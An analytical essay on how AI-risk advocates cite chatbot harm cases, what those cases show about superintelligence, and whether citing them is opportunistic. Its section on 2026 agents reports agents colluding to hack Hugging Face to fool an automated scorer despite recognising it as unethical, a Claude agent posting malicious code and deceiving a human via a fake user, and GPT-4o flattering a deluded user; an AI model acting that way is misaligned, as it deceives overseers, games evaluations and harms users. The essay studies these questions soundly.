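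Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behaviour. On the supplement page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they write that an AI which acts nice 95 per cent of the time is not necessarily 95 per cent nice. On another page, *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they discuss experiments in which Claude models resisted attempts to make them harmful. They call the resistance weak evidence that Claude cares about harmlessness, because a model with some brittle substitute for harmlessness would resist too. That seems fair, since a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist losing it.

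But *If Anyone Builds It* also says that edge cases are the place to look for the difference between a friendly AI and a strange one. If so, good behaviour in an edge case has to count in favour of friendliness, just as GPT-4o's bad behaviour counted against it. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.5's good result in the 2026 experiment with a long delusional conversation is relevant evidence, and accepting only the transcripts that went badly would be inconsistent.

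In the forum discussion, one defender of the book replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, not empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This is a legitimate way to argue, just as an engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a load nobody has yet put on it. But if the argument doesn't rely on observations, Brooks's transcript doesn't support it.

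The optimists have a similar problem. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, finding faults and patching them, because this worked from GPT-1 to GPT-5. But an AI that behaved well only until it could win a conflict with humans would fit the same record. They also say that people rarely if ever catch AIs plotting to kill everyone. S.K. answers that no existing model could succeed, so none would gain anything by trying. A long run of successful patches is therefore good evidence about the next chatbot, but weaker evidence about superintelligence than it looks.

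### If superintelligence differs in kind

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves warn against relying too much on chatbots as evidence about superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It*, they call language models "noisy sources of evidence" and say that nobody knows how much a superintelligence would resemble them. AIs might rewrite themselves, or a breakthrough might produce a new kind of AI that is very different from today's.

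Collier objects that they need present AI to make superintelligence believable, and cite its misbehaviour, but also hold that studying it can teach us almost nothing about how to control a superintelligence. She calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". She also points out that in 2006, when Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, he already expected it to end up with alien values. He still expects this, and one of his reasons is now that nobody writes AI by hand. His conclusion probably did not depend on that premise, since it stayed the same when the premise was reversed, though both ways of building AI could lead to the same disaster for separate reasons.

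The warning weakens their use of the cases. The person whose estimate of a lasting gap rose from 20 to 24 per cent might think there is only an even chance that lessons from chatbots apply to superintelligence. If she keeps her original estimate of 20 per cent for the possibility that they don't, her overall estimate is 22 per cent.

Their argument still works as a rebuttal to people who expect superintelligence to be kind because today's chatbots are kind. These people must assume that lessons from chatbots apply to superintelligence, since otherwise today's kindness would be no comfort, but then the lesson of GPT-4o applies too. The argument doesn't, however, give a positive reason to expect extinction.

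Yudkowsky and Soares's more important claim about a difference in kind is that developers can learn from their mistakes only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone. Once it is powerful enough, they argue, a mistake is fatal, so every safeguard has to work the first time. Kraus reports that they compare this to a spacecraft that has passed its tests on Earth and then has to survive near Mars, but he doesn't think they make clear why the division should be so sharp. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AIs are powerful enough to resist control in some circumstances but not in others. They compare such AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world.

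The chatbot cases are consistent both with the view that developers can correct AI faults through trial and error and with the view that this would fail with a superintelligent AI. OpenAI corrected the fault, but only after users had come to harm and reporters had written about them. Trial and error usually works this way, but it requires people to survive the failure and report it.

Humans might also survive AIs with strange motives. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions safely, not one whose long-term aims they would be happy to see it pursue to the limit, and that this leaves more room for error. The chatbot cases bear directly on this proposal. GPT-4o followed neither OpenAI's instruction not to flatter people nor Brooks's requests for the truth, which seems discouraging, but OpenAI's later models have done much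 better.

### The agents of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 there was better evidence about proxy goals than the chatbot cases. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how an automated scorer would mark them, so that they could fool it. They pursued a high score instead of doing the task, much as ChatGPT had pursued approval instead of helping Brooks. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. METR could read the agents' reasoning alongside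 their actions, whereas the evidence that ChatGPT "knew better" mostly comes from asking it in a separate conversation. The agents' behaviour also can't be explained by a wish to keep customers engaged. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the cheating to training, which had sometimes rewarded it, and says the agents cheated more as training went on.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, and some of its figures support the view that the flaw is fixable. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198. Under ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company was unaware of the attack while it was happening.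 The middle stage that Barnett and colleagues described seems to have arrived, and the people meant to notice faults missed a large one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had warned about "sycophants" in 2021. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives her personal impression that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover.

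In November, Paul Christiano, who pioneered training on human feedback and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems would be in charge and nobody could stop them. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton attribute the risk to training that gives AI an incentive to score well rather than to help people. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code during a safety test and then used a fake user to persuade a human to accept it. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying it is "reasonably likely" that many people would die, which is a weaker claim than that everyone would.

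Christiano's view does not fit either hypothesis in the worked example. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better scoring and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current method better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. A flaw could therefore be fixable now and the gap could still return later. If so, OpenAI's success with delusions was to be expected and is only mildly reassuring. Christiano hopes that AIs will work out the solution themselves. Researchers will then need models that tell them when an idea is wrong, which GPT-4o failed to do for Brooks.

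## Whether citing the cases is opportunism

If the chatbot cases add so little to the argument for extinction, it is natural to suspect that risk advocates cite them because a dead teenager gets more attention than a theory about gradient descent. People who call this opportunism may have any of four complaints in mind:

- Risk advocates misdescribe the cases.
- They use the victims without caring about remedies that would help people like them.
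- They draw attention away from the harm AI does now.
- They hide their real aim behind child safety.

These complaints need separate answers. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares can hardly be hiding an aim that they put in the title of their book, but they may still describe the cases badly.

An opportunist's argument can be sound. Even if Yudkowsky had cited Allan Brooks's case purely to sell books, the transcript would still contain ChatGPT's reassurances, and the same conclusions would follow from them. Motive matters more when readers rely on an advocate to choose the cases and report them fully, since few people check the newspaper report.

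### Whether the descriptions are accurate

Katherine Dee thought it lazy of Yudkowsky to blame AI first. John Gruber made a similar complaint about The New York Times, but it applies equally to anyone who repeats the newspaper's stories more confidently than it reported them.

In June 2025, Yudkowsky wrote that the Times "reports that ChatGPT talked a 35M guy into insanity". He left out that the newspaper had also reported that the man, Alexander Taylor, had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. ChatGPT may well have pushed Taylor into a crisis, but the diagnoses are the fact most likely to make a reader doubt it. Even the short summary in eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* mentions them.

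Leaving them out made the post more shocking but did not strengthen his argument, which depends on what ChatGPT wrote. If the user has schizophrenia, it is arguably worse for ChatGPT to play along with Juliet.

People write posts on X quickly, but Yudkowsky and Soares had two more months to prepare the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, which again lists Taylor's death without his diagnoses. They don't seem to have a policy of hiding diagnoses, because the same list mentions a woman who was managing her schizophrenia well until ChatGPT persuaded her to stop her medication. The list also includes a man who changed his diet on ChatGPT's advice, developed a rare illness and arrived at an emergency room paranoid. His paranoia seems to have come from the illness, so his case is an example of dangerous medical advice and poor evidence that chatbots steer people into delusions.

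The supplement adds that many of the people in its stories had no history of mental illness and no worrying risk factors. That may be true of the stories, but journalists look for surprising cases and often depend on relatives for the medical history. In Scott Alexander's survey, people with no such history or risk factors were a small minority of the cases.

Soares's statements about Adam Raine have a different problem. He told The Guardian that the case "illustrates the seed of a problem" that would become catastrophic with smarter AI. In the same interview he stated as fact that chatbots drive teenagers to suicide and that their makers did not intend it. He may be right about both, but the Raine lawsuit has not yet resolved either claim.

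The World Health Organization's guidance for journalists advises against reducing a suicide to a single cause. Soares isn't a journalist, but a newspaper interview reaches the same readers, some of whom may be suicidal. He could have said that ChatGPT encouraged a suicidal boy and advised him against leaving a sign for his family. The published transcripts support that, and it would have served his argument just as well.

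Some people who worry about AI have noticed that their own side cites evidence selectively. A commenter on LessWrong complained that people often mention the suicides but never mention a study in which 3 per cent of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being asked, that the chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The researchers collected their data in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Omitting the study doesn't affect an argument about what chatbots aim at, but would mislead people in a campaign about whether chatbots are dangerous to talk to.

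The complaint about accuracy is therefore partly justified. The errors are mostly small, but nearly all of them make the cases look more striking than they were.

### What the bereaved families want

Immanuel Kant held that we should never treat a person merely as a means. The word "merely" is important, because every inquiry into a fatal accident uses the dead as a means of learning something. This use becomes objectionable if the people doing it don't care about the victims, or about others in the same danger.

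Yudkowsky and Soares invite this suspicion when they write that the harm to vulnerable people is tragic but "isn't why we're highlighting this case". The sentence clarifies their argument, though a bereaved parent might find it cold. Yudkowsky has also criticised the companies for profiting from such users, telling The New York Times that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user" (excerpted in Longreads, 2025).

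Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died in 2024, has asked for fairly specific things. According to Fortune, her lawsuit said she wanted to stop Character.AI from doing to any other child what it did to hers. In a statement published by the Center for Humane Technology, her lawyer Meetali Jain spoke of holding both companies and their developers accountable for "marketing a defective product". Futurism reports that Garcia asked a Florida senator to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a federal bill. According to a letter from the California State Senate (2025) about a companion chatbot bill, she also travelled to statehouses to ask for chatbot safeguards.

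On 16 September 2025 Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that her son's death resulted from "prolonged abuse by AI chatbots" (Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*). The next month Character.AI announced it would stop under-18s from chatting with its characters, and Garcia told NBC News that this came "about three years too late".

In a podcast episode released two days after her testimony, Soares argued for an international ban on AI research towards superintelligence (Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025)). Such a ban would do little for a teenager talking to an existing chatbot, and Garcia's measures would not stop a company from building superintelligence, although liability might make it more cautious.

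This difference doesn't show that Soares is indifferent. An engineer can properly cite a fatal crash as a reason not to build a larger aircraft of the same design. We would think badly of him only if he didn't mind the smaller aircraft staying in service. There is no sign that Soares or Yudkowsky opposes the safeguards Garcia wants. But Soares cites Raine's death in support of a ban that wouldn't have prevented it, without mentioning measures that might have. That is a real omission, though he could correct it in one sentence.

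Since then, some families and risk advocates have signed the same list of demands. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It also says companies should have to test chatbots before release for whether they increase suicidal thoughts or worsen mental illness, and should be liable for defects. Garcia, her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, and the Human Line Project, which supports people harmed by chatbots, endorsed it, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

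Garcia's endorsement is the clearest indication of what a bereaved parent thinks of a campaign against superintelligence. It doesn't show that she accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of strange drives, or that she approves of anyone using her son's death to support it. People sign long declarations for different reasons, and one organisation added a note that some provisions on liability and competition needed more work.

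Adam Raine's parents don't seem to have said publicly what they think of existential-risk campaigns, or of Soares's comments about their son. By suing, they made the case a public matter, so Soares was free to discuss it. But he did so within weeks of the lawsuit and while promoting a book, so it would have been considerate to ask them first. It isn't publicly known whether he asked.

### Whether the cases distract from present harm

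The complaint about attention is older than the chatbot cases. Hanna and Bender made it in 2023, as did the editors of Nature, who wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply to the editorial). That June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called talk of existential risk a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. She later endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, which suggests she now sees some room for both concerns.

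*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test. It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were and how much they would matter.

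On a five-point scale, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm about a quarter of a point higher than the control group did. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points, whereas concern about immediate harm should have fallen if the headlines were a distraction. In the third, people in all the groups thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

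In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop. A small distracting effect is still possible, but there is no consistent evidence of one.

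Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured people's opinions after they had read a few headlines. Critics such as Hanna and Bender are at least as worried about foundations, newspapers and legislatures, which have limited time and money. A voter can worry about both biased software and extinction, but a committee with time for only one of them has to choose, and the experiments can't show which it would pick.

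The evidence about money and lawmaking is scattered, and it doesn't suggest much distraction. The Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1 million over three years in 2021. In August 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, it gave the institute another $1.1 million over two years, which is a higher annual rate. That is only one funder, and grants take months to arrange. Concern about superintelligence has clearly not stopped legislators from working on child safety either. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* (2026) reports that American states saw dozens of bills on child safety and AI in 2025, with well over a hundred expected in 2026.

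Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, describes another way existential-risk campaigns might harm work on present problems. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that money going to the opposing camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, although AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Her complaint could be right even if the campaigns don't distract individual voters.

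The complaint about distraction doesn't fit the chatbot cases well, because anyone who cites Raine's death is talking about a present harm. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found almost no Google searches for "AI regulation" during the publicity for the extinction statement and the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Searches rose only in late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides. Risk advocates seem to be benefiting from attention to present harms more than diverting it.

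They might still redirect that attention. Someone who hears about Raine from Soares could become worried about superintelligence but no more interested in how ChatGPT treats teenagers. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines kept the two subjects apart, so their experiment didn't test this. A new experiment could give all participants the same account of Raine's death, add Soares's conclusion for half of them, and then ask everyone their views on rules for chatbots.

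### Child safety as a way in

The best evidence for the complaint about hidden aims comes from people who want to reduce the risk of extinction. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. In October 2025 they and their colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person answered 15 questions by picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, then those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

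Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should begin with harms people already care about and turn that concern into rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and liability. They write that the idea of a child drawn into suicide by an AI "strikes an emotional note of rare, shrill purity". They explain that vivid stories make people overestimate how common something is, and say that this may have happened with Raine's death. But they still recommend such stories to raise interest in AI policy "regardless of how common they may be".

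That comes close to recommending that campaigners benefit from a mistake they know their audience is making. Campaigners could easily avoid this by telling Raine's story and also saying that such deaths appear to be rare.

Messages about delusions were less effective than messages about children who had died. One message, written in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, did badly enough to pull down the average for all the messages about mental health. A cynical campaigner following this research would cite Raine and Setzer and leave out Brooks, although his case is better evidence.

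Trippenbach and colleagues published their strategy under their own names, so it isn't secret, but the parents who see the resulting campaigns are unlikely to read the paper. A group can honestly tell them that it wants audits because they would protect children now and might prevent something much worse later, but it deceives them if it implies that it cares only about children.

Groups differ in how openly they state their fear of extinction. ControlAI puts extinction in the headline of its page *Superintelligent AI* and asks visitors to support a prohibition on superintelligence. Jeffrey Ladish, who founded the research group Palisade, told an audience of content creators in Berkeley that he tries to tell strangers "I think we might all die." The Philadelphia Inquirer found that some videos backed by such groups leave out the direst forecasts, and that the groups' new political allies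 don't necessarily share their worst fears. One video maker at the Berkeley event said a video about an AI experiment had flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it got 10 million views.

A video can leave out extinction without being dishonest, since nobody has to state all their beliefs every time they speak. A reasonable test is whether allies would feel cheated if they learned the speaker's other beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares do well on that test, because it would be hard to join them without hearing about extinction.

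### Arguments over the alliance

Risk advocates could also defend working with child-safety groups by arguing that both need many of the same rules. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* makes this case. Danny Weiss of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compares AI products to car seats, which companies must test before parents can use them. His group preferred an early version of a California bill that would have required safety audits of AI models. An auditor who can check whether a model encourages self-harm may also be able to check whether it helps people make weapons.

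The overlap is only partial. Transformer notes that a ban on marketing emotionally manipulative chatbots to children would do little to protect adults and even less to address wider dangers. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, worries about a patchwork of laws that treat each risk differently. He would prefer federal rules on transparency and auditing that cover risks to children among others.

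The policy writer Anton Leicht goes further in *AI & Child Safety*, arguing that narrow measures such as age checks would fail even the children they are meant for. Children lie about their age or move to worse services, and when Britain introduced online age checks, downloads of software that gets around them soared. A narrow rule also gives companies an excuse after a death, since they can say the system worked and the child or the parents broke the rules. OpenAI already makes a similar argument, that Raine violated its terms of use.

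Leicht isn't convinced that current chatbots are especially good at causing delusions. He cares more about how persuasive later systems will be, and he is open about wanting to use the anger over teenage suicides to start a broader debate. If he is right about age checks, using the anger this way doesn't betray the families, because broader rules would protect their children better. But that conclusion is convenient for someone who already wanted broader rules, and some narrow measures work, as OpenAI's training on delusions did. Leicht might answer with one of his own warnings, that a company can train for a test score without solving the problem.

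On LessWrong, some people object to the alliance for almost the opposite reason. One commenter called children's safety "a pretty bad thing to focus on" because most activism in its name does a great deal of harm, and thought it would be useful for AI only by accident. Another replied that these activists are among the few people who have won restrictions on AI that companies actually enforce, such as the tight limits on image generators. But the second commenter agreed that some of one children's group's demands, such as stopping schools from contacting pupils on social media, have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Working with such a group may mean supporting those demands too.

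### The Utah bill

The most detailed accusation of hidden aims concerns a state bill. *The AI Safety Racket*, an article in the conservative newsletter The Dossier, reports that Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, on 14 January 2026. Five days later he introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. Parents testified about what chatbots had done to their children. The White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in March without a floor vote.

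According to The Dossier, the talk of children was only for show. The bill applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models, and it resembled a California law on advanced AI. The newsletter also traces the campaign's funding to people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes existential risk seriously. It claims that people in the movement often consider children "a utilitarian calculation and nothing more", which is a slur and not an argument about the bill.

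The rest of the accusation has some substance, but it doesn't show that anyone hid what the bill did. By the newsletter's own description, HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans, protect child users and protect employees who report dangers, so protecting children was a real part of the bill. Its title referred to transparency, and any legislator could read which companies it covered. Those companies would presumably have included OpenAI, whose chatbot Raine used. But if the same revenue threshold applied to the duty to protect children, the bill would probably have missed Character.AI, a much smaller company whose chatbot Setzer used, which suggests that the bill wasn't written mainly for children.

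The timing of the donation looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Encode bought the bill, because campaign groups in the United States often give money to politicians who already agree with them. A more serious criticism is that, according to the newsletter, Encode's campaign presented opposition to HB 286 as an "attack on children". If so, that was unfair, because people could oppose the bill for reasons unrelated to children, and the White House's stated reason was its own policy on AI.

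Encode did not keep its wider concerns secret, since it endorsed the Pro-Human declaration's call to prohibit superintelligence. But it matters more whether the parents who testified knew about the bill's other purposes, which The Dossier doesn't report. They were Encode's allies if it had told them, but otherwise they have a fair complaint, even if the bill would have helped their children.

### Other people's uses for the cases

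AI companies also use child safety to advance their own interests. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* describes the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked children's organisations to endorse a set of policy proposals. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded the coalition, but organisers told the San Francisco Standard that nobody had mentioned the company's role. The proposals resembled California legislation that OpenAI had backed and that Wilkins says would have protected AI companies from liability. One organiser described "a very grimy feeling", and at least two organisations withdrew their support when they learned of OpenAI's involvement.

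OpenAI has also been quick to blame other people's words for violence, while denying in court that it is responsible for what followed from its own chatbot's words. After someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed incendiary talk by "doomers", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. An account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

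None of this excuses risk advocates. The children's groups that OpenAI misled had reason to be angry even if they agreed with some of the proposals. Parents would have the same reason if a safety group recruited them while concealing its interest in superintelligence.
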